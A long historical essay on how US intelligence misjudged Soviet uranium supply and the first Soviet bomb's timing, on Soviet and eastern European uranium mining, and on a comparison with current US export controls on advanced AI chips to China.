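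Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic affairs at the State Department, explained the July 1949 estimate in a note to his superiors. The date of the first Soviet bomb depended on the reactor, while the uranium supply determined how many bombs the Soviets could have by 1957. American intelligence had definite proof that the Soviets were starting to make heavy water on a large scale, but had not heard even a rumour of them making or buying graphite pure enough for a reactor. If they used only heavy water, a shortage of it would prevent them from having a bomb before mid-1951.

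The analysts had wrongly assumed that the Soviets would use a heavy-water reactor. Igor Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that the project would use graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The strict Soviet specifications for the calcium should have suggested graphite, because a heavy-water reactor tolerates more impurities than a graphite one. Lowenhaupt found it odd that nobody had drawn this conclusion, and supposed they had missed it because the United States used the same very pure uranium in both kinds of reactor.

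Arneson's figures also show that some of the ore estimates were badly wrong, but the range for existing Soviet stocks was about right. He put these stocks at 1,325 to 2,150 tons of oxide, which would contain about 1,125 to 1,830 tons of uranium. (The lower metal figures in the table suggest that the analysts expected about a quarter of this uranium to be lost in processing.) Stocks taken from Germany and deliveries from Saxony and Czechoslovakia came to nearly 1,400 tons by then, not counting output from the Soviet mines. The lower end of the range, which the analysts thought most probable, was therefore too low.

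Their forecast of future supply was far too low. They expected the Saxon deposits to run out in about a year and all the mines then working to be exhausted by 1957, after yielding a total of 2,500 tons of uranium metal for the Soviet Union. Wismut alone had probably produced more than 2,200 tons of uranium by the end of 1950, and it kept mining for another forty years. The analysts also put Saxony's current output at 250 to 400 tons of oxide a year, less than half the likely figure for 1949.

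Besides the ore supply, the estimate of the 1957 stockpile depended on the assumption that the Soviets would leave uranium in the reactor long enough to get twice as much plutonium from each ton as the Americans had been getting. Arneson thought that a country short of uranium would be more willing to take the risks involved. If the Soviets did not take them, he wrote, the maximum stockpile might be only half as large.

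None of this explains why the analysts thought 1953 more probable than 1950. Lowenhaupt writes that the engineers who ran his section worked out the minimum time for a job and then judged how far it would slip. By that method, the three years between 1950 and 1953 were their allowance for Soviet delays. The belief that uranium was scarce may well have lengthened that allowance. Steury says that analysts thought the shortage of high-grade ore cancelled out any advantage the Soviets gained from German scientists or espionage. But the estimates contain no calculation that derives 1953 from the ore supply, and the tonnages they give would not have led to that date.

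The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August, five days after the CIA repeated its forecast. On 20 September, three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it, CIA analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date (Burr 2009). In October Hillenkoetter told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was comparing the test with the earliest date the CIA had thought possible, but the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, read out the date it had thought most probable.

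### Vacuum pumps and boron

Distilling calcium requires good vacuum pumps, and the Bitterfeld plant's main supplier was in Wetzlar, in the American zone. In mid-1947 a former Bitterfeld engineer told the Americans that the pumps were late and that the plant also lacked heat-resistant steel for its containers. The American headquarters in Europe promptly stopped all shipments of both to the Soviet zone. Washington had already restricted exports of vacuum pumps in April 1946, which blocked an order from Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York.

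Western governments created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to coordinate bans on exports to the Soviet bloc in November 1949, after the first Soviet test. The 1946 restriction on the pumps must therefore have been American, although Lowenhaupt says that they went on the "COCOM" list that year and Steury attributes that year's restrictions to the committee. Lowenhaupt's quotation marks suggest that he was using a later name as shorthand. The difference matters because a ban by one country does not stop a buyer from going to another.

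Soviet buyers could still buy many goods even in America. CIA collectors watched a group at Amtorg that bought about $3 million worth of goods apparently meant for the atomic project, including machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. In June 1947 one member tried to buy the type of leak detector used in American uranium-235 plants. By January 1948 he and a colleague were working from London.

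The ban on pumps hurt Bitterfeld. In September 1947 its output of distilled calcium fell to between 100 and 300 kilograms a day, partly because several stills had to share one pump and all stopped when it failed. Lowenhaupt doubted that the controls slowed the Soviet bomb, but he was sure they had forced Soviet-bloc industry to make a wider range of equipment. CIA analysts were more confident at the time, judging in March 1948 that a shortage of laboratory equipment was keeping Soviet atomic plants close to the limit of their capacity. Steury thinks this belief probably helped push their forecast to 1953 or later, but the analysts had very little evidence from inside those plants.

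In the spring of 1948 Welsh proposed sabotaging the calcium. A pinch of boric acid would have made it useless for reactors, but the plant's routine tests might have detected the extra boron. Charles Campbell, one of Lowenhaupt's colleagues, remembered that the Manhattan Project had made boron that was nearly 90% boron-10, the neutron-absorbing isotope that makes up 20% of natural boron. The saboteur would need only about a quarter as much of it, and a chemical test would not show that the boron was unusual. The Americans lent the British some, without any paperwork, for the sabotage plan, called Operation Spanner. Then Bitterfeld stopped distilling its calcium. Contaminating undistilled calcium would have taken more boron, and Welsh's agent refused to add the larger amount. After the Soviet test, the boron went back into storage in America.

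### Why the analysts trusted the ore figures

Lowenhaupt, who had been one of the analysts, blamed their own hubris. He wrote that in June 1947 nobody had considered that the Soviets might know exactly what they were doing and that the American ore estimates might be too low. The analysts' report fits this account. The Soviets had ordered far more calcium than the known ore required, and the analysts concluded that the Soviets were planning badly. Hubris describes this mistake but does not fully explain it, since the same people had been open-minded enough to follow the calcium for years.

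Steury suggests that the analysts, most of whom were scientists, were used to hard data and distrusted information from spies. This seems doubtful, because the information from Bitterfeld consisted largely of weights, chemical analyses and shipping documents, and an American laboratory had tested the metal. The ore figures, by contrast, were guesses about unseen rock. Burr says that the CIA's estimates office failed to consider the calcium at all. That may be true of the September 1949 paper, but the June 1947 report discusses the calcium, and the analysts in 1949 calculated how much uranium it could be used to produce.

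A better reason to doubt the calcium evidence was that an order for calcium shows how much uranium the buyer hopes to process, which may be more than the buyer has. In 1946 the Soviets asked for enough calcium to make 720 tons of uranium a year, when their total uranium supply that year was about 100 tons. The analysts were right that the Soviets did not have the uranium yet, but they should have asked why the Soviets expected to get it. Between October 1946 and March 1947, engineers at Bitterfeld also designed calcium works for the Soviet Union that could supply enough calcium to make 50 to 60 tons of uranium a month, with a first stage that the Soviets could double in size. Lowenhaupt later thought that the analysts should have followed up on this option to double. Even without it, the works could have produced enough calcium in about four years to process the 2,500 tons of uranium that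 Arneson expected by 1957.

Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, gave the most specific diagnosis. On 29 September 1949 he complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", meaning that estimates of the uranium inside the Soviet Union relied entirely on pre-war geology. His criticism of the method was right, and the CIA's analysts had been admitting since 1948 that their reserve figures were shaky. But he overlooked the largest error. The July 1949 estimate attributed more than four-fifths of current Soviet supply to other countries, and it was most wrong about Saxony, where thousands of miners could have told the Americans that the work was still expanding. A better figure for Soviet ore also could not have changed the estimated date of the first bomb much, because the existing figures already allowed enough uranium for one.

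Steury follows Charles Ziegler, an anthropologist who studied early American atomic intelligence, in reporting that many scientists saw the lack of high-grade ore as a principal handicap for the Soviet project. The analysts were therefore repeating a mistake shared by the experts they consulted, who were relying on much the same pre-war literature.

Pavel Sudoplatov, a Soviet intelligence chief, suggested in his memoirs that the Soviets had deceived the Americans about their uranium. Steury rejects this claim because the Americans' confidence came from pre-war surveys. The timing supports him, since the scarcity premise had taken hold by the spring of 1945, before the Soviets had much of a uranium industry to conceal. The Soviets did hide a great deal, but that is different from planting false information. According to Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Soviet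 documents referred to uranium as lead, tar, phosphorus or bismuth, and the code names changed over time and differed between plants.

Historians also disagree about whether the government was badly organised for atomic intelligence. Houghton argues that this work broke down after the war. In August 1945 the Army proposed keeping the wartime teams that had tracked German science and sending them all over the world, but the government rejected the plan. A directive of January 1949 divided scientific intelligence among several departments. Gallagher and Rovner reply in *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies* that the real problem was the exclusion of outside scientists after the war.

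Poor coordination can hardly explain the treatment of the calcium, because the same small group collected the reports from Bitterfeld and compared them with the ore. The argument about outsiders is stronger for geology, since Lowenhaupt's section did consult Spedding and Union Carbide about calcium, and talking to geologists helped lead the CIA to raise its reserve figures in 1948. But six months later the agency reported that it still lacked the information to revise its forecast. On 24 August 1949 it could say only that the Soviets were developing ways to use low-grade ore, on a scale it could not estimate.

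## How long the shortage delayed the Soviet bomb, and how it ended

In August 1949 the CIA knew that the Soviet Union was learning to use low-grade ore but could not tell on what scale. Later figures show that Soviet uranium supply roughly doubled or tripled every year from 1946 to 1949. A lack of uranium held the project back until the summer of 1945. After that the Soviets usually had more uranium than they could turn into reactor fuel, and most of the delays came from the factories and the reactor.

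### Supply by source

The fullest series of deliveries comes from a chronicle that the Wismut company published in 1999. The table rounds those figures to the nearest metric ton of uranium. It also includes the stock captured in Germany and the Czechoslovak delivery of 1945, which the chronicle leaves out.

| Year | Soviet mines | Captured stock | East Germany | Czechoslovakia | Bulgaria | Poland | Total |
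|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 15 | Up to 255 | – | Up to 31 | – | – | Up to 300 |
| 1946 | 50 | – | 15 | 18 | 27 | – | 110 |
| 1947 | 129 | – | 150 | 49 | 8 | 2 | 338 |
| 1948 | 183 | – | 321 | 103 | 18 | 9 | 634 |
| 1949 | 279 | – | 768 | 147 | 30 | 43 | 1,267 |
| 1950 | 417 | – | 1,224 | 281 | 71 | 64 | 2,057 |
| 1945–50 | 1,072 | Up to 255 | 2,478 | Up to 630 | 154 | 118 | About 4,700 |

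The captured stock was about twice what the mines delivered in 1945 and 1946, excluding the doubtful Czechoslovak figure. East Germany became the largest source in 1947 and supplied more than half of the total over the period.

The sources differ most on how much uranium the Soviet mines produced. For 1946, the chronicle lists 50 tons, while the Soviet documents that Ichikawa uses imply 39, although the two nearly agree on imports. The mining enterprises reported recovering only about 20 tons. The larger figures may count the uranium in the ore, and the smallest may count what came out of the mills. Soviet mills recovered about 56% of the uranium, and 56% of 39 tons is 22, close to the 20 tons reported. If this explanation is right, the first column of the table shows nearly twice as much uranium as the Soviets could use.

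The figures for 1950 agree better. The chronicle's total is within about 1% of the 2,080.7 tons that Ichikawa reports as Soviet mine output, so his figure almost certainly includes the uranium from eastern Europe. For Czechoslovakia, Tomek's table has 241.4 tons and the chronicle has 281.4, so one of the two figures probably contains a miscopied digit. Hakl's figure of 281 supports the chronicle. Brumme also found contradictory figures for deliveries from eastern Europe and attributes them to the secrecy of the time.

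In 1946 Bulgaria supplied more uranium than either Czechoslovakia or East Germany. The Soviet State Defence Committee had ordered the takeover of Bulgaria's Bukhovo mine in January 1945. Bulgarian deliveries fell to 8 tons in 1947, which suggests that the 1946 figure included ore from old stocks, as the first Czechoslovak delivery had. Poland began deliveries in 1947.

Soviet geologists estimated reserves at only about 500 tons in Bulgaria and between a few dozen and a little over a hundred tons in Poland. By the end of 1950 Poland had already delivered about as much as they thought it had. One Russian author whom Ichikawa cites says that the Soviets in effect cancelled mine development in both countries in 1951. But Soviet documents from 1952 and 1953 contain plans to search the whole of Poland and to use camp prisoners to raise output in both countries. *Uranium Production in Eastern Europe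 and Its Environmental Impact* (Norman, 1993) reports that Poland kept producing uranium until 1972, which makes the documents more convincing.

Ore from eastern Europe was also richer. East German ore averaged 0.15% uranium in 1948 and Jáchymov's averaged 0.14% in 1946, about twice the grade of Central Asian ore. (The 2–7% that the CIA's informant reported for Jáchymov's best mine was presumably the grade after workers had picked out the waste rock.) The Soviets therefore had to crush and treat only about half as much rock for each ton of uranium, and the mines were in places that already had railways.

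### From uranium to plutonium

At first Kurchatov had only 700 grams of uranium powder left over from before the war, according to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* (2015). The Uranium Commission had counted 1.5 tons at the end of 1940, so presumably other institutes held the rest or the scientists had lost track of it during the German invasion. Kurchatov's first reactor, a research reactor in Moscow called F-1, took 46 tons, and in May 1945 he had about six. Until then, the uranium shortage alone was enough to prevent him from building a reactor.

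Kurchatov lacked more than uranium. Soviet chemists made their first kilogram of uranium metal only in the autumn of 1944, and his laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff. The bomb became Stalin's first priority only after Hiroshima, as Shamberg (2001) emphasises in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. With more uranium in 1943, Kurchatov might have built a reactor earlier, but still with a small staff and in a country fighting for its survival.

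The German stock ended the shortage within a few weeks, but F-1 did not start until 25 December 1946, about eighteen months later. At first nobody was in much of a hurry. According to Oleynikov, Nikolaus Riehl and the other captured Germans spent the summer of 1945 in country houses and spas near Moscow. The Soviets took them to the Bolshoi ballet, and Riehl toured central Russia and the Volga to find a site for a uranium factory. After Hiroshima, Stalin demanded quick results, and on 20 August he created a special committee to run the project.

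Riehl's group then went to Elektrostal, east of Moscow, to make uranium metal at Plant No. 12, a munitions works with some 400 buildings and 4,500 employees. In 1945 the plant made one kilogram of high-grade metal from the captured oxide, and it had to raise this to tens of tons within about a year. Lowenhaupt reports that in October 1946 the Soviets were flying calcium from Bitterfeld to Moscow, although it was cheap enough to send by rail. They were evidently short of a material they needed to make the metal, although they had plenty of oxide. F-1 also needed graphite of a purity that Soviet industry had not made in bulk before.

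The captured stock was still indispensable to F-1, because by the end of 1946 Soviet mines had supplied less than half of the 46 tons the reactor needed. Oleynikov concludes that German material made up most of the fuel in F-1 and in the production reactor that followed, and that the stock was large enough to start both.

The production reactor, A, was near Kyshtym in the Urals. It had a design power of 100 megawatts, took a first load of 150 tons of uranium, and began operating on 19 June 1948. F-1 and A together needed 196 tons. Ichikawa gives 150 tons for both, perhaps mistaking A's load for the total. Groves's minimum working stock of 100 tons, given in the letter later published by the US State Department, would have been enough for F-1 but not for A.

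By the end of 1947 the Soviets had received about 460 tons of uranium from mines and up to 255 tons from Germany. Even if the mills recovered only 56% of the mined uranium, they had

460 × 0.56 + 255 = about 510 tons,

more than two and a half times what both reactors needed. They were probably shorter of pure calcium. Bitterfeld had distilled only about 112 tons by then, and only half of it was pure enough. At two tons of uranium for each ton of calcium, the good half would have made about 110 tons of metal, too little to fill A. Elektrostal may have had other calcium or used some of the poorer batches. But on these figures the Soviets would have gained more in 1947 from better vacuum pumps at Bitterfeld than from another mine.

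Once A was running, the amount of plutonium depended on how steadily it could operate. The Canadian reactor NRX was designed to make 7 grams a day at 10 megawatts, or 0.7 gram for each megawatt. At that rate A would have made 70 grams a day at full power, and the 6 kilograms for a bomb would have taken

6,000 ÷ 70 = about 86 days.

A reactor that started on 19 June 1948 and ran without a break would have made 6 kilograms of plutonium by mid-September, but the Soviets did not have their first plutonium metal until the middle of 1949. Cooling the fuel and separating the plutonium took some of the time in between, and breakdowns account for some of the rest. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a book by the Russian author A. K. Kruglov, Holloway notes that Kruglov describes start-up problems at both the plutonium reactor and the uranium enrichment plant. Holloway attributes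 much of the project's harm to people and the environment to haste. Nothing in his review suggests that a lack of ore kept the reactor idle.

The Americans, who had thousands of tons of ore, took almost exactly as long as the Soviets to get from a first reactor to a first test. They needed about 21 months to reach the B Reactor and another 10 to test a bomb, while the Soviets took 18 months to get from F-1 to the A reactor and another 14 to test theirs. If a uranium shortage delayed the Soviet project much, it must have done so before F-1 started, unless the Soviets would otherwise have been considerably faster than the Americans. They might have been, since they had stolen American designs and knew that the bomb would work.

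### How much time the shortage cost

Kurchatov's colleague Yuli Khariton, who had helped to find the German uranium, said Kurchatov believed it had saved the project a year. This is the best-informed judgement available, but it is second-hand, and Khariton's part in the find gave him some reason to think it important. Oleynikov suggests that the captured uranium may even have made the project possible.

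Supply figures allow a rough check. The next table shows when the Soviets would have had 46 tons of uranium for F-1, and 196 tons for both reactors, from different sources. It assumes that the mills recovered 56% of all mined uranium and that output was even within each year. To obtain 46 tons, the miners would then have had to dig ore containing

46 ÷ 0.56 = 82 tons,

and 350 tons for both reactors.

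| Source of uranium | Enough for F-1 | Enough for both reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Captured stock and all mines | Summer 1945 | Summer 1945, or spring 1946 if the stock held only 170 tons |
| All mines, without the captured stock | August 1946 | End of August 1947 |
| Soviet mines alone | February 1947 | November 1948 |
| *Date the reactor actually started* | *25 December 1946* | *19 June 1948* |

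Even without the captured stock, the mines would have produced enough uranium for F-1 four months before it actually started. But Elektrostal would still have had to turn that uranium from concentrate into metal. If this and the other work had again taken eighteen months, F-1 would have started in early 1948, more than a year late. If Elektrostal had learned to make the metal using the first small batches from the mines, the delay might have been only a few months. Kurchatov's estimate of a year is towards the upper end of this range.

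With only its own mines, the Soviet Union would not have had enough concentrate for both reactors until November 1948. If making the metal had then taken six to twelve months, and the test had followed fourteen months later, as it did with reactor A, the Soviet Union would have tested its bomb between the summer of 1950 and early 1951, a year to a year and a half later than it did. That would still have been more than two years before mid-1953, the CIA's most probable date.

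These dates assume that the Soviet mines would have produced the same amount with or without the mines in Saxony. Without Saxony, Stalin might have sent more people to Central Asia, or the Soviet mines might have developed more slowly for lack of German experience and equipment. Such a calculation can establish when there would have been enough uranium to fill a reactor, and it can rule out uranium as the cause of a delay that occurred when the Soviets already had plenty. It doesn't tell us when Stalin would have ordered a reactor if Kurchatov had been able to offer him one in 1943.

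Gordin counts the uranium shortage among the things that slowed the Soviet project most. This is right for the years before 1945, and for the size of the effort throughout. But he does not say how many months the shortage added, and it seems unlikely to have added many after the war. He points out that no country has built its first bomb faster than the United States, whose Manhattan Project took three and a half years. The Soviet Union took four years from August 1945. If the American time was close to the minimum, all the Soviet difficulties of those four years together added about six months.

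Uranium from both sides of the Czechoslovak–German border mattered more for the Soviet arsenal than for the first test. It made up about two-thirds of the uranium that the Soviet Union obtained from mines between 1946 and 1950. A page from the Historical Association states that this uranium vitally affected the timing of the arms race as well as its course. Its effect on the first test is doubtful, however, because the captured stock, the Soviet mines and Bulgaria could have filled both reactors by the end of 1947 without it.

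In the first year or two after the test, however, ore probably did not limit even the size of the arsenal. At full power all year, reactor A would have made about 25 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four bombs. At 200–400 grams of plutonium per ton of uranium, that would have taken some 65 to 130 tons, and the mines delivered ten times that much in 1949. The second production reactor did not start until April 1950. The enrichment plant also needed uranium, as did each new reactor for its first load, but by one account that Ichikawa cites, the uranium mined in 1950 would have met Soviet needs for two years. Mining at that rate would have built up a reserve, although Ichikawa treats the amount as too little.

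The shortage therefore seems to have made the Soviet bomb more expensive without delaying it much. It forced the Soviet government to employ well over 100,000 people in uranium mines by 1949, many of them conscripts or convicts, to get as much uranium as the Shinkolobwe mine could have supplied with a small fraction of that workforce.

### How uranium stopped being scarce

According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, American potters and glassmakers used only about 140 metric tons of uranium oxide a year before the war, and by 1937 Union Minière had stockpiled enough for thirty years. A prospector who found a new deposit would have had no buyer.

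The Manhattan Project created demand for uranium but did little to encourage prospecting in the United States. It needed uranium quickly, and the fastest domestic source was waste from vanadium mills. Chenoweth writes that the project's refinery at Grand Junction, Colorado, handled the sludge from some three million tons of this waste. The Colorado Plateau supplied less than 2.7 million pounds of uranium oxide, so each ton of waste yielded less than a pound on average, or under 0.05%. From 1943 to 1946, the plateau produced the equivalent of about 260 metric tons of uranium a year.

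In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission began to guarantee prices for uranium ore, which set off a rush of prospectors to the plateau. The government was the only legal buyer of uranium in the United States, and it could lose interest or cut its price during the years a miner might need to open a deposit. With a guaranteed price, he could work out in advance whether a particular grade of ore was worth digging. Rock that had been just too poor to mine became part of the country's reserves without any new discovery.

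The guarantee also paid people to search places the wartime survey had left out, such as the country around Grants, New Mexico. The survey's geologists had examined the Chinle formation, a layer of rock, only around Temple Mountain in Utah, because only that part had produced radium.

South Africa's gold ore contained too little uranium to be worth mining for uranium alone. But as in Colorado, companies mining for other metals had already paid to dig and crush the rock, so the buyers had to cover only the cost of extracting the uranium. Once the extraction process worked, waste from the gold mines became one of the West's main sources of uranium in the 1950s.

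Without a market price to raise, the Soviet government could achieve the same effect by accepting higher costs. In the early 1950s the cost of Wismut's uranium rose quickly from 395 to 450 roubles a kilogram, and the company eventually worked ore with as little as 0.02% uranium. The Soviet standard for ore was 0.2% oxide, but the mills took rock a tenth as rich.

Finding better ore took longer. The government sent out 90 prospecting parties in 1945 and had raised the number to 245 by the beginning of 1947. Soviet geologists discovered 55 deposits between 1943 and 1955, but 39 were small, and the authorities had removed ten of those from the register by 1955.

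The Soviet authorities punished some geologists for failing to find more uranium. In 1949 and 1950 the secret police investigated a group who had worked in Siberia and accused them of hiding deposits. The authorities sentenced them to between 10 and 25 years in labour camps in October 1950, but dropped the case in March 1954 for lack of evidence.

Better instruments helped more. In the 1950s Soviet geologists began mounting radiation detectors on freight trains, aircraft and helicopters, which let them cover in a day what a party on foot might cover in a season. Laverov and colleagues credit the aerial surveys of 1950–60 with finding four new uranium regions, all in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Three deposits in these regions each held more than 20,000 tons, as much as the whole of the old Karamazar district. Estimated Soviet reserves rose from 1,400 tons in January 1947 to 265,000 in the early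 1960s.

Processing made one of the finds, on the Mangyshlak Peninsula by the Caspian Sea, worth mining. The uranium there is in the bones of fossil fish, scattered through clay. The ore contains only 0.03–0.05% uranium, less than the ore that had caused such trouble in Central Asia. But the bones wash out of the clay easily, leaving a concentrate two or three times as rich, and they also contain phosphate. Soviet geologists found the deposit in 1954, and mining began ten years later.

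In other places Soviet engineers stopped digging. They pumped a solution down boreholes into the ore, let it dissolve the uranium, and pumped it back out. The first trial, in 1956, failed because they had no good material for capturing the dissolved uranium. Ion-exchange resins, which capture uranium as the liquid flows past, solved this, and large-scale use began in 1965. The method let engineers mine deposits in loose, waterlogged rock, where a shaft would have flooded or collapsed. It made the Kyzyl Kum desert, mostly in Uzbekistan, the largest uranium region in the Soviet Union by reserves.

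Czechoslovakia used the same method at Hamr, north of Prague, where ore averaging 0.12% oxide was good enough. Norman puts the resources of that district alone at 200,000 tons of uranium. In 1945 Soviet experts thought Jáchymov, the only important Czechoslovak mine at the time, had about 1,000 tons left.

Ichikawa dates the end of the Soviet shortage to between the late 1950s and the mid-1960s. The major discoveries therefore came too late to contribute to the first bomb, which depended on captured oxide and on mines that most pre-war companies would have considered hopeless. By 1970 the Soviet Union was producing 17,500 tons of uranium a year, about 350 times as much as in 1946, and used only a tenth of it for peaceful purposes.

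Western estimates remained too low for decades. In 1993 Norman put total Soviet output up to 1989 at 160,000 tons, equal to just over nine years of mining at the 1970 rate. He put the whole Soviet bloc's output at 490,000 tons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Estimated world uranium production and consumption, 1945-2000* later gave 754,000 for the East and 1,245,000 for the West, presumably in metric tons. The eleven additional years it covers can explain only part of the difference between its figure for the East and Norman's for the Soviet bloc.

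The same table puts Western military use at 264,000 tons. The figures for the East balance only if its military use was about 457,000 tons. The East, which had been expected to run out of uranium, therefore put over 70% more of it into its weapons programme than the West did.

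## Advanced chips compared with uranium ore

Soviet miners eventually disproved the belief that Moscow would run short of uranium. American policy towards China now rests partly on a similar belief about advanced chips, which provide most of the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since October 2022. Many officials in Washington regard them as a chokepoint, a supply that others can withhold from a rival that needs it and cannot readily replace it.

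### What the United States controls

The best AI chips combine a processor, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is a stack of memory layers beside the processor that supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Making either requires specialised machines, most importantly lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. The US government restricts sales of advanced processors, HBM and the most advanced machines to China.

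Very few companies make any of these. According to the 2025 AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, the American company Nvidia dominates AI chip design, Taiwan's TSMC dominates production, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Most HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The United States therefore needs allied governments to cooperate, much as it needed Belgium's agreement to get the Congo's ore. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as the most important of them.

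The US government has tightened and loosened the rules several times. In 2023 it added more types of chipmaking machine to the controls and extended the licence requirement for them beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

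That announcement caused some confusion about Chinese companies operating abroad. Quartz (2026) reported that subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences. In response, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) maintained in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that exporters had needed a licence all along if the buyer's parent company was headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going.

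Meanwhile the American government had relaxed its policy on one older chip, Nvidia's H200. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, from 15 January 2026 it would consider applications to sell the chip to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. In May it approved sales to ten large Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Forkast reported that the deals then stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them.

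### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent time on advanced American chips in another country, even though it was not allowed to buy them. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. BIS (2026) described the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits on shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. Access is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in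 each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750 H100s.

That limit is low, because large AI data centres hold tens of thousands of such chips. An operator cannot easily avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

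The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is an American company or its subsidiary. Certain chip designers will find it harder to have a foreign factory treat their processors as unrestricted. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

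John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the measure in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed loopholes that China had used for years. The rule has not been in force long enough for anyone to measure its effect, which will depend partly on what exporters know about their customers' customers.

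### Published comparisons with nuclear material

Supporters of chip controls tend to compare chips with enriched uranium or enrichment plants, and seldom with ore. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that export controls on fissile material have helped make nuclear catastrophes rare, and that chips resemble enriched uranium because they too require intricate manufacturing and large resources. It also argues that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI model can do, citing a correlation of over 95% between compute and scores on standard tests. It concludes that governments should license each sale of advanced chips, record where the chips go and send inspectors to check.

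But the paper proposes these controls mainly to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states. To restrain a great power such as China, it relies on the threat that rivals would sabotage a dangerous AI project. Its argument therefore offers little support for the belief that withholding chips could hold China back for many years.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws the analogy more carefully, comparing training a model to enriching uranium, a chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and data to the uranium. The paper presents the comparison as encouraging because inspectors have kept track of nuclear material for decades. Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making them depend on a single company, whereas each type of equipment controlled by the main group of nuclear exporting countries has between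 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The same paper gives two reasons for caution. Customs officers can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but chips emit none. More seriously, anyone who obtains the weights of a trained model can skip the expensive training, while someone who obtains a bomb design still has to get the plutonium. The paper suggests that controls on compute may delay a country from getting a capability without preventing it.

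*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as its model. Under that treaty, countries may export nuclear equipment only to states that accept inspection. The paper proposes letting states buy chips in large quantities if they accept similar checks on them. This would give buyers a reason to cooperate, which the present controls do not give China.

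The AI Frontiers article criticizes the comparison on the grounds that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. It calls these "specialized minerals" and describes nuclear technology as dependent on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". This is close to the earlier premise that uranium was scarce. Nobody mines plutonium in useful amounts, and uranium ore turned out to be widespread. The difficult part of making a bomb was building the reactors and separation plants, and in that respect nuclear material is more like chips than the article allows.

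The article has a better argument about use. Governments can separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons fairly well, but companies use the same AI chips for commerce, science and war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) makes the same objection, though it concedes that bombs and large AI models both require finite physical inputs. The difference affects how much a policy of denial hurts civilian business. When the Trust bought up uranium, the only civilian customers who lost much were potters and glassmakers. Restrictions on chips cost American companies sales in one of the world's largest markets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has an obvious commercial interest in the question, has called the comparison of AI chips with atomic bombs stupid, according to Tom's Hardware.

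Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. More efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the chokepoint, according to the paper, and rivals will get around any single point of control. But a control that eventually fails can still cause a useful delay, so the amount of compute China can obtain in the next few years matters more to the policy than whether the chokepoint is permanent.

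### How many chips China makes

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Epoch converts both totals into the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. By that measure, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

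Memory currently limits Huawei more than processors do. The next table gives Epoch's median estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for its 2026 chips.

| Memory | Chips it can supply |
|---|---|
| Slower memory than HBM, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM from the Chinese companies CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
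| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six will use Chinese HBM, and a third will use foreign memory. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its old stockpile this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

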